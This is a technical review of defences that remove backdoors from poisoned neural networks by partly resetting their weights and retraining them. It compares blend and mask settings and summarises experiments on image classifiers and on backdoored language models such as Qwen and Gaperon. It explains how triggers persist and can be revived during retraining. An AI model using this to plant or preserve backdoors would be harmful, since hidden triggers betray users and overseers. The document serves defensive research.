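Researchers write the blend in several ways, and their settings are easier to compare once converted to a common form. Zaidi and colleagues use λθ + γN with λ = 0.4 and γ = 0.1. Han and colleagues use a single number for both parts, which amounts to fixing β at 1. Mallik, Janowski and colleagues (2026), in *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?*, start a larger language model from a smaller one. They multiply the smaller model's weights by 0.4, pad them with zeros to fit the larger model, and add noise with a standard deviation of 1/√width, where width is the layer size. For a square weight matrix, this is as much noise as a full Xavier initialisation.

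The last column below gives the cosine similarity with the original weights, again on the assumption that θ and N have equal length.

| Source | Purpose | Factor on θ | Factor on N | α | β | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash and Adams | Updating image classifiers | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.025 | Over 0.99 |
| Zaidi and colleagues | Improving accuracy | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.97 |
| Lee and colleagues, small models | Removing abilities | 0.4 | 0.06 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.99 |
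| Lee and colleagues, Gemma-2-2B | Removing abilities | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| Mallik and colleagues | Enlarging language models | 0.4 | About 1 | 0.6 | About 1.7 | 0.37 |

Three of the rows have the same α, but the weights change direction far more in the last of these than in the other two. Readers therefore learn little about what happened to the network from a report that gives only the share "mixed". None of these researchers applied the blend to a poisoned model, so the table shows which strengths people have found workable for other purposes, not which ones remove a backdoor.

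A defender could also blend more than once. Zaidi and colleagues divided training into as many as 25 stages and reset the network between them. Accuracy dropped suddenly at each reset and then recovered quickly. The extreme case is to shrink and perturb after every training step, which Ash and Adams point out is very similar to training with a strong, noisy penalty on large weights. Such a penalty would be one form of the regularisation that Davidson suggested against password-triggered loyalties.

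Repeating the mixing may not help if the weights keep returning to the same region. *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (2025) describes a method that trains many networks in parallel and periodically restarts them. It applies shrink and perturb to half of the networks and fully re-initialises the other half, in case the weights are in a bad region that shrink and perturb cannot escape. This is a precaution, not evidence that such regions exist, but a defender could likewise worry that the weights will stay in a region where the backdoor works.

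### Resets that leave some weights alone

A masked reset replaces some weights outright:

θ' = (1−m)⊙θ + m⊙N

Here m is a list of zeros and ones, one for each weight, and ⊙ denotes weight-by-weight multiplication. A weight is entirely random where m is 1 and exactly what the attacker delivered where m is 0. A dense blend changes every weight but preserves much of the pattern among them.

Blending and replacement are hard to compare by percentage. If a defender replaces a randomly chosen share p of the weights with random ones of similar size, the cosine similarity with the original is about 1−p. Replacing 20% of the weights therefore gives about 0.80, which changes the direction of the weight vector much more than a 60% blend at β = 0.1, even though 80% of the weights stay unchanged.

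*Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* replaced about that share overall, but varied it by layer. In an 18-layer ResNet, the share was 1% in the first layer, rose in steps to 27% in the last blocks of layers, and was 10% in the final classification layer. The paper based these uneven shares on plots of how a network poisoned with a patch trigger grouped images after a reset but before retraining. Resetting weights only in an early layer scattered the groups of clean images but left the trigger tied to the attacker's label. Resetting only in a late layer kept the clean groups and partly broke up the triggered one. Resetting the same number of weights, but at an equal percentage in every layer, broke the trigger's link to the label but also jumbled the clean images. The plots are flattened views of a single attack, so they justify little more than trying uneven ratios. They suggest that a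 blend with one α for every layer may disrupt early layers more than necessary.

Resetting only the last layers leaves any trigger detectors in earlier layers intact, as happened in Gu and colleagues' Swedish sign network. The layer-wise method that Zaidi and colleagues tested resets everything after the first block of layers, retrains, then resets everything after the second block, and so on. It also rescales the weights in the blocks it keeps to the size they had at initialisation. The first block never receives any random values, so only the retraining could remove a trigger detector there. When Ash and Adams shrank and perturbed only the last layer, the method failed even at its original purpose, doing no better than a plain warm start.

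A defender can also reset selected neurons. Han and colleagues describe two methods that keep networks able to learn by resetting neurons that contribute little. ReDo resets neurons whose average activity, relative to the average for their layer, falls below a threshold. Continual backpropagation also takes into account how strongly each neuron is connected to the next layer.

Neither method was designed to remove backdoors, but a neuron that fires only when the trigger is present would look idle on clean data, so ReDo might well reset it. However, a backdoor can also use neurons that are active on clean inputs, which ReDo would not reset. Fine-pruning, an older defence based on the same idea, removes idle neurons from one late layer and then fine-tunes the model. In *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data*, it left an average ASR of 22.55% across six attacks on CIFAR-10, no better than the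 21.31% left by fine-tuning alone.

### Biases and normalisation layers

Most of a network's weights sit in large matrices, but each layer also has offsets, usually called biases. Many networks have normalisation layers too, which bring the signals to a standard spread, multiply them by a learned gain and often add a learned shift. People who blend networks treat these smaller sets of numbers differently:

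- Lee and colleagues shrink them by 1−α like everything else but add no noise to them.
- Mallik and colleagues shrink them and add noise, exactly as they do for the matrices.
- *The Butterfly Effect* (2025), a study of how small disturbances alter the course of training, leaves them alone so that the signals after each normalisation layer keep their usual distribution.

Shrinking is sensible for biases, since a fresh bias is usually zero. A fresh gain is usually 1, so shrinking a gain moves it away from that value. In a network that stores its gains directly, α = 1 would set them all to zero and block the signal rather than produce a random initialisation. A more consistent rule would move each number towards its own fresh value, so a gain g would become (1−α)g + α and a bias b would become (1−α)b. Leaving the gains and biases untouched keeps the network stable, but it keeps numbers that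 the attacker chose. There are few of them compared with the matrix weights, and nobody seems to have measured whether they can preserve a backdoor through a blend.

Batch normalisation layers, common in image classifiers, store running averages of their inputs during training. A program that blends only the trained weights will skip these averages, so after the blend they still match the received network. Retraining on clean data updates them. A defender who wants to measure the blend's damage before retraining should first recompute the averages on clean images, because otherwise the outdated values will cause some of the lost accuracy.

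## Why might a partial reset remove a backdoor but spare ordinary skills?

Blending and masking damage a network without regard to what its weights do. They can help against a backdoor only if the backdoor and the ordinary skills differ in how they take the damage or in how they recover from it. The argument that they do has four steps:

1. The reset damages the backdoor.
2. Enough of the network's ordinary structure survives to make recovery faster than training from scratch.
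3. Retraining on trusted data strengthens ordinary skills and never presents the trigger.
4. Retraining therefore rebuilds the ordinary skills and leaves the backdoor broken.

The evidence here comes from calculations on simplified networks and from experiments that prune, perturb or probe poisoned models. None of those experiments blends a poisoned model with random weights and then retrains it.

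### Shrinking alone keeps the backdoor

At β = 0, only the shrinking by λ = 1−α remains. Take a network with L weight matrices and no biases or normalisation, whose layers use the ReLU function σ(z) = max(0, z). This function keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The network's scores for the possible classes are

f(x) = W_L σ(W_{L−1} … σ(W_1 x))

Multiplying a number by a positive λ never changes its sign, so σ(λz) = λσ(z). The first layer of the shrunken network therefore produces λσ(W_1x). The second layer multiplies this by λW_2 and produces λ²σ(W_2σ(W_1x)). Each further layer contributes another factor of λ, which gives

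f_λ(x) = λ^L f(x)

All the scores shrink by the same factor, so each input keeps the same highest-scoring class, whether or not it contains the trigger, as Ash and Adams prove. In a ten-layer network at α = 0.6, the scores fall to about a ten-thousandth of their original size and the ASR doesn't change.

The exact result does not hold for networks with biases. Suppose a neuron in layer l fires only if its incoming signal exceeds a threshold b, which the network implements as a negative bias, and the earlier layers have no biases. Shrinking multiplies the signal by λ^l but the threshold only by λ, so the neuron now needs a signal 1/λ^(l−1) times as strong, or 6.25 times for a third-layer neuron at λ = 0.4. Shrinking could therefore switch off a neuron that detects the trigger, but it would also switch off an ordinary neuron with a similar threshold. In Ash and Adams's experiments, a simple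 network with biases began to lose accuracy only when λ fell below 0.6.

Batch normalisation largely restores the result, because it cancels any factor common to all of a layer's signals. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, point out that scaling a neuron's weights and bias together changes nothing if batch normalisation comes next. If the defender also shrinks the normalisation's gains and shifts, each layer's output shrinks by one factor of λ, which the next normalisation removes. Provided the defender recomputes the stored averages, only the final layer's bias changes in relative influence in a plain chain of such layers. Ash and Adams found that only extreme shrinking reduced a ResNet's accuracy.

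Shrinking does more to a transformer, the design behind most language models. A transformer's attention heads set how much each token draws on the others by multiplying two vectors, both computed with the head's own weights. Shrinking those weights by λ multiplies the attention scores by λ², unless the design normalises the vectors first. At α = 0.25, the scores fall to 56% of their former size and the head spreads its attention more evenly, which changes what later layers receive. This may help explain why Lee and colleagues could use shrinking without noise on Gemma-2-2B. They say the purpose is to damage the whole network, and that shrinking alone can be enough.

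### What noise and masks break

For a ReLU classifier, the damage has to come from the random numbers. Consider a single layer with weight matrix W. Let t be the direction, of length 1, in which the trigger pushes the layer's input, and u the output direction, also of length 1, that favours the attacker's class. The strength of the trigger is then uᵀWt, which we can set to 1. After a blend with α = 0.6, it becomes

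uᵀW't = 0.4 × 1 + 0.6β × uᵀNt

Suppose the random weights are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.2, as Xavier initialisation gives for a layer with 25 inputs and 25 outputs. The term uᵀNt then also has a standard deviation of 0.2, so at β = 0.1 the noise along this readout has a standard deviation of 0.012. The surviving trigger signal of 0.4 is 33 times as large, so the noise barely hides it. Even at β = 1, the signal is more than three times the standard deviation of the noise.

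The noise affects a deep network more than this suggests, because it also spreads into the other outputs. Across all 25 of them, its length is about 0.06, or 15% of the surviving signal's. Suppose the layers are linear, pass on signal and noise equally well, and each add fresh noise in this proportion. After ten layers, the noise is then about half as long as the signal. At β = 1, the noise is longer than the signal after a single layer.

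None of this is specific to the trigger. An ordinary feature of strength 1 also falls to 0.4 and picks up the same noise.

A masked reset is as likely to break an ordinary feature as a backdoor if both depend on the same number of weights in the same way. Suppose the backdoor depends on one path through ten particular weights, the reset replaces each weight independently with a probability of 20%, and replacing any of the ten breaks the path. The path stays whole with probability 0.8^10, or about 11%. An ordinary feature that depends on ten particular weights in this way has the same chance of surviving.

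The usual answer is that ordinary skills are redundant. A classifier can recognise a dog by its ears, muzzle or fur, so it can lose some of these cues and still be right. A skill that has ten separate paths and needs only one has about a 68% chance of surviving the same reset. A backdoor is much more vulnerable if it has a single path, but not if it also has ten.

The all-or-nothing path is also somewhat oversimplified, since most neurons add up many inputs. If the trigger's signal is spread evenly over many ten-weight paths, about 11% of the paths survive and the signal keeps about 11% of its strength. The backdoor is then almost certainly weaker, but it is unlikely to disappear completely. Whether the weakened signal still controls the output depends on the other signals it competes with.

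### Triggered predictions often outlast clean ones

There is fairly good evidence that backdoors in image classifiers withstand damage better than ordinary skills do. In *PSBD*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained poisoned ResNets on CIFAR-10, then randomly switched off neurons (dropout) while the networks classified images. At a suitable dropout rate, about 80% of predictions on clean images changed, but almost none of those on triggered images did. Nearly all the changed predictions switched to the attacker's class. In an unpoisoned network, dropout affected images with and without the trigger about equally.

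Li and colleagues suggest that the network learns the trigger faster and more firmly than ordinary features, and that some of its neurons come to favour the attacker's class. When dropout removes the details that identify a clean image, this bias determines the prediction. The pattern was weaker on Tiny ImageNet, where most of the changed predictions went to a single class other than the attacker's.

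Pruning gave an even more lopsided result in *Quarantine* (2022). Chen, Zhang and colleagues repeatedly trained a poisoned network and removed the weights closest to zero. With more than 99.97% of the weights gone, the network kept nearly all of its backdoor, but its clean accuracy had fallen to chance. However, they trained on the poisoned data between rounds of pruning, which kept strengthening the backdoor. They also removed only the smallest weights, whereas a random mask replaces weights regardless of size.

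Hou, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *IBD-PSC*, multiplied the gains and shifts of some of a network's batch normalisation layers by 1.5, starting with the last and working backwards. For all three attacks they examined, the network's confidence in its original prediction fell on clean images but hardly changed on triggered ones. The scaling has an effect because a network in use normalises with stored averages, which no longer match the enlarged signals. A blend shrinks the gains and shifts instead of enlarging them, so the experiment is only a rough guide to the effect of blending.

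These results count against the idea that a reset will destroy the backdoor and leave clean accuracy intact. A defender who raises α until the ASR drops may well destroy the ordinary skills first. The argument can still hold in that case, because retraining can repair ordinary skills that the reset has badly damaged, provided it doesn't repair the backdoor too.

The drift towards the attacker's class might help. Clean data normally provide little training signal to change the neurons that favour that class. But if a reset makes the network assign clean images to it, retraining on the correct labels would penalise the bias directly. This is a guess, since Li and colleagues did not retrain their damaged networks, and they used dropout rather than mixing in random weights.

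### Do backdoors sit in few, fragile or late weights?

Wu and Wang provide the best evidence here that a small part of a network can carry the backdoor. They searched for small changes to neurons that would cause the most errors on clean images. Changes of the same size caused more errors in poisoned networks than in an unpoisoned one, and the poisoned networks assigned most of the misclassified images to the attacker's class. They then removed the most sensitive neurons from an 18-layer ResNet, which has 4,810 neurons and 11 million weights.

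Wu and Wang used only 500 clean images and did no fine-tuning. Across six attacks, the average attack success rate fell from 97.6% to 1.2%, and clean accuracy fell from 94.0% to 92.5%. The backdoor evidently depended on neurons that the networks could lose with little effect on clean accuracy. But Wu and Wang chose those neurons deliberately, whereas a 20% random mask would leave most of each neuron's weights unchanged.

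In language models, some backdoors depend heavily on a few attention heads. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that poisoned models attend far more to trigger tokens than to other tokens, most clearly in the top 1% of heads. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) made individual heads in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct spread their attention evenly, so the heads no longer selected particular tokens. Doing this to a single head in the layer that mattered most to the original backdoor reduced the attack's success by about 40%. The backdoor was therefore not very redundant, though disabling one head was far from enough to remove it.

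Other evidence suggests that the backdoor and the ordinary skills share neurons. In *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained poisoned image classifiers to do badly on clean images in one run and on triggered images in another. The neurons whose weights changed most in one run tended to be the same in the other. This overlap helps a defender find backdoor neurons without knowing the trigger. It also means that resetting those neurons lowers accuracy on clean images somewhat, as the researchers acknowledge.

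In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) found similar sharing in language models. They studied the Gaperon models, which switch from English to French or German after a sequence of three Latin words. The developers had put this harmless backdoor in during pre-training. The researchers gave each model a fake trigger and replaced one attention head's output with its average on real triggers. If this made the French or German continuation more likely, the head carried information about the trigger. They used a similar test to find the heads that represent the language of ordinary text.

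Of the ten most important heads on each list, three to six were the same, depending on the model and language. Chance would produce almost no overlap. Damaging the shared heads would weaken the backdoor but also the model's ability to write in the right language, and ordinary French text would then help rebuild them. The researchers leave open whether harmful backdoors work the same way.

The idea that backdoors are fragile has some support from the shape of the loss. Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024), in *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*, compared the curvature of the loss around the weights of a poisoned network and an unpoisoned one. The steepest curvature was 616 in the poisoned network and 20 in the other, and the total over all directions, called the trace, was 7,098 and 130. For small independent noise with standard deviation s in every weight,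 the average rise in the loss is approximately

½ s² × trace

At s = 0.01, this is 0.35 for the poisoned network and 0.006 for the unpoisoned one, so random noise should disturb the poisoned network far more. But the curvature describes the loss on training samples, not the ASR, so it doesn't show which behaviour would break first. Karim and colleagues describe the poisoned network as being in a sharper minimum for clean data, which suggests that its clean skills may be more fragile than the backdoor. That would fit the dropout results.

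Backdoors also do not reliably sit in late layers. Hou and colleagues start their scaling at the end of the network because earlier work on image classifiers had found complicated trigger features in deep layers. In the Gaperon models, by contrast, information about the trigger forms between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the network. When Lin, Yu and colleagues added their own backdoors to the poisoned Qwen model, the most important layer for the original trigger moved from the 18th to the 4th. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on detecting backdoors, concludes that backdoors change weights both locally and throughout a network, in ways that depend on the task and the architecture.

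This uncertainty favours a blend over a mask that targets particular layers, because a blend reaches every matrix weight wherever the backdoor sits.

### What retraining has to work with

The ordinary skills must recover faster than they would from random weights, or the defender might as well discard the received model. Ash and Adams found such a speedup in unpoisoned classifiers, which supports this part of the argument, though training took longer the more they shrank the weights.

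Plain fine-tuning can fail because the gradients on clean data are tiny, and shrinking the weights can enlarge them. Suppose that a three-layer ReLU network without biases scores the correct class 8 points above its only rival. It gives the correct class a probability of 99.97%, so the gradient is tiny. Shrinking at λ = 0.4 multiplies every weight by 0.4, which multiplies the lead by 0.4³, to 0.51 points. The network still chooses the same class, but with a probability of only 63%. After allowing for the smaller weights that the gradient passes through, the gradient for each weight is about 180 times as large as before.

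However, the quickest way to reduce the new error may be to make all the weights larger again. In this simplified network, that would restore the trigger's old strength along with everything else. More generally, any structure that survives the reset and helps the network relearn ordinary skills can also help it relearn the backdoor. Rescaling is not enough after noise or a mask, because some weights then point in the wrong direction and retraining has to correct them individually.

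### Why distillation needs the damage

A student that starts as an exact copy of its teacher has nothing to learn from it. Distillation usually minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities q differ from the teacher's probabilities p:

D(p‖q) = Σ p_k log(p_k / q_k)

If q = p for every class k, each logarithm is zero and so is the loss. Zero is the lowest possible loss, so the gradient is also zero, and neither the weights nor the backdoor change, however much data the defender uses. The reset makes the student differ from the teacher on clean inputs, and distillation corrects this difference. Training on labelled data always leaves some error to correct, though it may be very small.

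*Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* assumes that clean inputs never activate the backdoor in the teacher, so the student copies only normal behaviour. This seems reasonable when the trigger is a small yellow square, but two findings weaken the assumption. Wu and Wang made poisoned networks choose the attacker's class on clean images by perturbing only the networks' neurons, so clean images can activate the same mechanism as the trigger. In the Gaperon models, ordinary German text uses many of the heads that the German trigger uses.

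An advocate of the reset can reply that ordinary text trains only the later part of the backdoor, the heads that make the model write German. It contains nothing that would teach the model to reconnect the three Latin words to those heads if the reset has cut the connection, or to remove the connection if it has survived.

### Does retraining rebuild only the ordinary skills?

In the single-layer example, if the trigger contributes 1.0 to the attacker's class and the image's ordinary features contribute 0.6 to the correct class, a blend with α = 0.6 reduces these contributions to 0.4 and 0.24, ignoring the noise. The attacker's class still scores higher. If retraining then restores the ordinary features to 0.6 but leaves the trigger at 0.4, the correct class scores higher. If retraining instead enlarges all the weights together, the trigger returns to 1.0 and the backdoor works as it did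 before the reset.

The good outcome also depends on how dominant the trigger was. For the correct class to win after retraining, the surviving trigger must be weaker than the restored ordinary evidence, which requires

α > 1 − (ordinary strength / trigger strength)

A trigger three times as strong as the ordinary evidence needs α above about 0.67, and one ten times as strong needs α above 0.9. The dropout experiments suggest that some triggers dominate strongly. A deep network may need a lower α than this formula gives, because a trigger signal with its own path loses strength at every layer.

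Whether retraining restores the trigger depends on how much it overlaps with ordinary inputs. When a layer receives a clean input h, one training step changes its weights to W' = W − ηghᵀ, where η is the learning rate and g is the gradient at the layer's output. The layer's response to the trigger direction t then becomes

W't = Wt − ηg(h·t)

If t is at right angles to every clean input the layer receives, h·t is always zero, and retraining leaves the response to the trigger unchanged after the reset. The ordinary skills recover and the backdoor does not, as the argument requires. But 0.4 of the backdoor's original strength remains. That is too weak to determine the output, though a little training on triggered inputs could revive it. A penalty on large weights would shrink the remainder, because training on clean data does not restore it. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a typical penalty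 of 0.0005, it would lose about 63% of its strength over 20,000 steps. Plain fine-tuning with the same penalty would also shrink the backdoor, but from a starting strength of 1.0.

If t overlaps with clean inputs, retraining also changes the response to the trigger, possibly for the worse. A backdoor that shares features with ordinary skills could therefore return when retraining restores those features. The calculation treats one layer in isolation, but retraining a real network also changes the earlier layers, which determine t.

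Lin, Liu and colleagues set the weights they had linked to the backdoor to zero and found that ordinary fine-tuning on clean data could partly bring the backdoor back. They therefore penalised large gradients during the repair. Their reset targeted specific weights and used no random values, but a blend with random weights would need the same kind of clean retraining afterwards.

Lee and colleagues tested how much the starting weights matter when the final behaviour is the same. They trained a small language model on English and Korean, and another, the "oracle", on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle in both languages until its outputs were almost identical to the oracle's, and did the same with a model that started from random weights. When they next trained all three on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the other two,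 which learned at about the same speed.

The bilingual model still had some of its Korean after imitation training, even though its outputs no longer showed it, while a model started from fully random weights never had any. This is a good reason to damage the weights before distillation, but a partial reset deliberately keeps some of the old weights' influence. Lee and colleagues could also include Korean text in their imitation data, whereas a defender who doesn't know the backdoor has only clean retraining data. Those data contain no triggered inputs, so the model gets no examples of how it should respond to the trigger.

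## What happened when poisoned image classifiers were partly reset?

*Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* is the closest test of the whole procedure. It randomly reset part of a poisoned classifier, without first looking for the backdoor, and then retrained the classifier by distillation. This masked reset replaced about a fifth of the weights instead of blending all of them with random ones. Other researchers have reset weights they suspected were involved in the backdoor, reset only the last layer, or started again from an entirely random copy.

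### A random mask and 2,500 unlabelled images

The student network starts as a copy of the suspect network, an 18-layer ResNet, with some of its weights replaced by random values. These weights are chosen at random, and the share replaced rises from 1% in the earliest layers to 27% in the last blocks.

The suspect network then acts as the teacher, and the student trains for 100 passes over 2,500 clean images to match its class probabilities. These come from the teacher's scores z, softened by a temperature T:

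p[k] = exp(z_k/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

A higher temperature spreads the probability over more classes, so the student also learns which wrong classes the teacher scored highly. This method needs the reset because a student identical to its teacher would have nothing to learn.

The researchers trained 14 poisoned CIFAR-10 networks for each of six attacks, varying the target class and random seed. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same networks with the same number of images and passes, but with correct labels and no reset. The table gives the average ASR in per cent.

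| Attack | Received network | Plain fine-tuning | Reset and distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.93 | 9.70 | 3.00 |
| Blended | 100.00 | 5.20 | 4.90 |
| Input-aware | 91.35 | 9.46 | 1.96 |
| Label-consistent | 99.55 | 97.14 | 1.81 |
| SIG | 95.09 | 5.41 | 0.91 |
| WaNet | 97.15 | 0.98 | 9.86 |
| Average | 97.18 | 21.31 | 3.74 |

Clean accuracy fell from 92.74% to 91.59% with the reset and to 91.98% with plain fine-tuning.

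The averages overstate how much the reset helped against most of these attacks. Without the label-consistent attack, ASR averages 6.2% after plain fine-tuning and 4.1% after the reset. Against WaNet, the reset did worse than fine-tuning, and doubling the number of unlabelled images raised the remaining ASR to 16.67%.

The reset worked well against the label-consistent attack, though. The attacker leaves every label correct but distorts some images of the target class so that their ordinary features are hard to learn from. A small checkerboard in each corner then becomes the easiest way to recognise the class. Fine-tuning barely weakened this backdoor, while the reset and distillation nearly eliminated it.

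The reset probably explains most of that, not the distillation. In one variant, the researchers discarded the teacher's probabilities and trained the student only on its top class for each image. The teacher classifies about 93% of clean images correctly, so this is close to ordinary labelled training after a reset. This variant had an ASR of 1.86% for the label-consistent attack and an average of 2.77% over all six attacks. A difference in learning rates could still explain part of the gap with plain fine-tuning.

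On GTSRB, a set of German road signs in 43 classes, the reset made a bigger difference. Fine-tuning left an average ASR of 54.87%, including 99.99% for BadNets and 96.59% for SIG. The reset left an average of 0.54% and no more than 1.59% for any attack. Clean accuracy was 97.05% after the reset, compared with 97.91% for the received networks and 99.81% after fine-tuning, which benefited from labels. On ten classes of larger photographs from ImageNet, however, fine-tuning alone was enough. It left an average ASR of 1.7% across four attacks, and the reset left 2.4%.

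The researchers did not test a dense blend, or distil into a student with entirely random weights, which would have shown whether keeping 80% of the weights was worthwhile. Replacing 20% of the weights gives a cosine similarity of about 0.80 with the received network. If the received and random weight vectors have equal length, a blend reaches the same similarity at α = 0.43 when β = 1, or at α = 0.88 when β = 0.1. Those would be sensible settings for a first comparison, although equal similarity does not guarantee equal damage to the backdoor. The researchers also did not test an attacker who knew about the reset and tried to make the backdoor survive it.

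### Where to put the damage

The researchers compared three ways of spreading the reset across the layers, replacing about 20% of the weights each time.

| Reset ratio | Average ASR (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Increases with depth | 3.74 | 91.59 |
| Same in every layer | 3.87 | 91.39 |
| Decreases with depth | 2.11 | 86.30 |

All three removed most of the backdoor. Concentrating the damage in the early layers lowered the attack success rate a little further but also reduced clean accuracy by about five points. According to the paper, accuracy fell because the student lost too many low-level features and could not recover them just by matching the teacher's outputs.

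The first two rows are nearly tied, which is encouraging for blending because blending usually applies one α to the whole network. Before retraining, the equal reset had jumbled the clean images much more than the increasing reset, but distillation evidently repaired the difference. A network's state immediately after a reset is therefore a poor guide to its state after retraining.

### When the teacher passes the backdoor on

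A defender without labels may also lack images like those the model was trained on. To test this case, the researchers reset poisoned CIFAR-10 networks and retrained them on images from other datasets.

| Retraining images | Average ASR (%) | Highest ASR (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 from CIFAR-10 | 3.74 | 9.86 (WaNet) | 91.59 |
| 2,500 German road signs | 17.99 | 83.89 (WaNet) | 82.59 |
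| 2,500 from Tiny ImageNet | 15.32 | 61.75 (Blended) | 91.06 |
| 20,000 from 1,000 ImageNet classes | 9.71 | 22.60 (WaNet) | 91.99 |

These failures are hard to detect from clean accuracy. The networks that still had an ASR of 61.75% for the Blended attack classified 92.88% of clean images correctly.

Blended, SIG and WaNet make slight changes across the whole image. The paper suggests that some photographs from the internet contain similar noise, and that road signs may happen to activate WaNet's warping backdoor. The teacher would then respond partly as it does to the trigger, and the student would copy that response. Consistent with this, the ASR for these three attacks rose as the researchers added more photographs from outside CIFAR-10. But with the total fixed at 2,000 images, the ASR tended to fall as the number of classes increased.

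This weakens the assumption that clean images never activate the teacher's backdoor. If the teacher is heavily poisoned, the attack can still partly succeed even with images from the right dataset. When the attacker used BadNets to poison 20% of the training images instead of 10%, the ASR was 19.3% after the reset, compared with 6.8% after plain fine-tuning. The researchers suspect that such a teacher is generally biased towards the attacker's class and that the student inherits this bias. At that poisoning rate, a defender who had labels would have done better to fine-tune on them and skip the reset.

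### Starting again from an entirely random copy

A student can learn a backdoor from its teacher even if it inherits none of the teacher's weights. Xu, Tao and colleagues, in *MEDIC*, train a new network of the same layout from random weights. The new network, or clone, has to match the activity of individual neurons inside the suspect network as well as classify clean images correctly. The matching part of the loss is

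L_clone = average over images x of Σ_i w_i(x) · ((f_i(x) − c_i(x)) / σ_i)²

Here f_i and c_i are the activity of neuron i in the suspect network and in the clone, and σ_i is the usual spread of that activity. The weight w_i(x) measures how important the neuron is for image x. It is large only if the neuron's activity on x is unusual and changing that activity would strongly affect the classification.

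The importance weights are essential. Matching all neurons equally still gave an average ASR of about 36%. The clone picked up much of the backdoor even though it started with none of the attacker's weights and saw no triggered images. So even a full reset can fail if the retraining copies a poisoned teacher too closely.

Cloning with the importance weights left an average attack success rate (ASR) of about 8% over nine attacks, compared with about 48% after plain fine-tuning. Both methods lowered clean accuracy by about two percentage points. Most of the tests used a Wide ResNet, another common image classifier, and clean images amounting to 5% of the CIFAR-10 training set. Cloning was no better than fine-tuning against BadNets (3.6% against 3.2%), but it reduced the ASR of a label-preserving attack from 100% to 16.8%, while fine-tuning reduced it only to 89.2%. The attackers in these tests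 had trained on altered copies of their images, and the researchers found that this makes backdoors much harder for other methods to remove.

Xu and colleagues also tested an attacker who tries to defeat cloning by choosing a trigger that strongly activates important neurons, which makes the clone more likely to copy the response. Cloning still cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 98.5% to 4.3%, while fine-tuning left it at 94.9%. Another attack used ordinary objects from two existing classes as its trigger, and cloning cut its ASR from 79.3% to 7.1%. These results are encouraging for cloning, but they provide little evidence about a partial reset, which leaves some of the attacker's weights in place.

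Cloning also gives some idea of what a full reset would have done in the earlier experiment. When Xu and colleagues used ordinary distillation to train a randomly initialised network on a small set of images, clean accuracy dropped noticeably. Matching the internal neurons largely avoided the drop because each image provides far more information that way than through ten class probabilities. A defender who plans to match only the outputs therefore has good reason to keep some of the received weights.

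### Resetting weights that look suspicious

A defender who can find the weights behind the backdoor can reset them without damaging the others. Lin and colleagues found that the neurons that change most when a network learns to do badly on clean images also tend to change most when it learns to do badly on triggered ones. Their defence, TSBD, uses this finding. They first train a copy of the network to do badly on clean images and record how much each weight changes. In the received network, they then select the 15% of neurons that changed most and, among those neurons' weights, set the 70% that changed most to zero. Finally, they retrain the network. Apart from using zeros instead of random values, this is a masked reset followed by retraining.

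These experiments are especially useful because the researchers measured the network before any recovery training. All figures in the table are percentages. All four backdoors began with an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 95%. The second column comes from a separate test of plain fine-tuning.

| Attack | ASR, fine-tuning without a reset | Clean accuracy just after the reset | ASR just after the reset | ASR, reset then plain fine-tuning | ASR, reset then penalised fine-tuning |
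|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.48 | 80.94 | 0.00 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| Blended | 96.11 | 82.72 | 0.00 | 6.39 | 2.61 |
| LF | 78.44 | 82.42 | 0.00 | 5.57 | 2.64 |
| SSBA | 74.79 | 83.10 | 0.00 | 7.60 | 1.66 |

The reset lowered clean accuracy by about ten percentage points and stopped all four backdoors from working. Plain fine-tuning then restored clean accuracy to about 91%, but it also made the backdoors slightly effective again. A penalty on large gradients limited this effect.

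For three of the attacks, plain fine-tuning worked far better after a reset than without one, which is some of the clearest evidence that a reset can improve on retraining alone. The results also show how much the choice of weights matters. When the researchers zeroed every weight in the suspicious neurons until the backdoor stopped, clean accuracy fell to between 69.5% and 76.4%. An untargeted blend or random mask would presumably have to do even more damage to stop the backdoor immediately.

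Blended is a good example of why results differ between papers. Plain fine-tuning left an ASR of 96.11% here but only 5.20% in *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data*, even though the defenders had the same number of clean CIFAR-10 images. Attacks with the same name can use different triggers, and the trigger in that paper was random noise. The random mask may therefore have been tested on an easy version of the attack.

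*Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples* describes a smaller reset that does use random values. The defence looks for suspicious neurons in much the same way, but only in the final layer, where each neuron produces the score for one class. In the paper's worked example, a Blended backdoor in a CIFAR-10 network, the search flagged two of the ten neurons, including the one for the attacker's class. The defence re-initialised those two neurons' 1,026 weights and offsets, out of about 11 million in the network, and then retrained the whole network.

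The attack success rate (ASR) was still 28.09% after the first few passes over the data, but fell to 0.49% by the eighth. Clean accuracy fell from 93.47% to 90.43%. The retraining also penalises the two neurons for pointing in the same direction as before, so the random values may account for only part of the effect. With 500 clean images, the method reduced the average ASR over 12 attacks from 98.18% to 1.23%. On VGG-19, a classifier with a different design, the average ASR after treatment was 12.66% over ten attacks, including 36.93% for SSBA.

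### Resetting only the classifier

The last layer of an image network, often called the classifier, turns the features that earlier layers extract into class scores. Min, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, replaced this whole layer with random values and compared three ways of retraining. The first trains all the layers. The second freezes the random classifier and trains only the layers before it. Feature Shift Tuning, the method they recommend, trains everything but pushes the new classifier weights w away from the old ones by minimising

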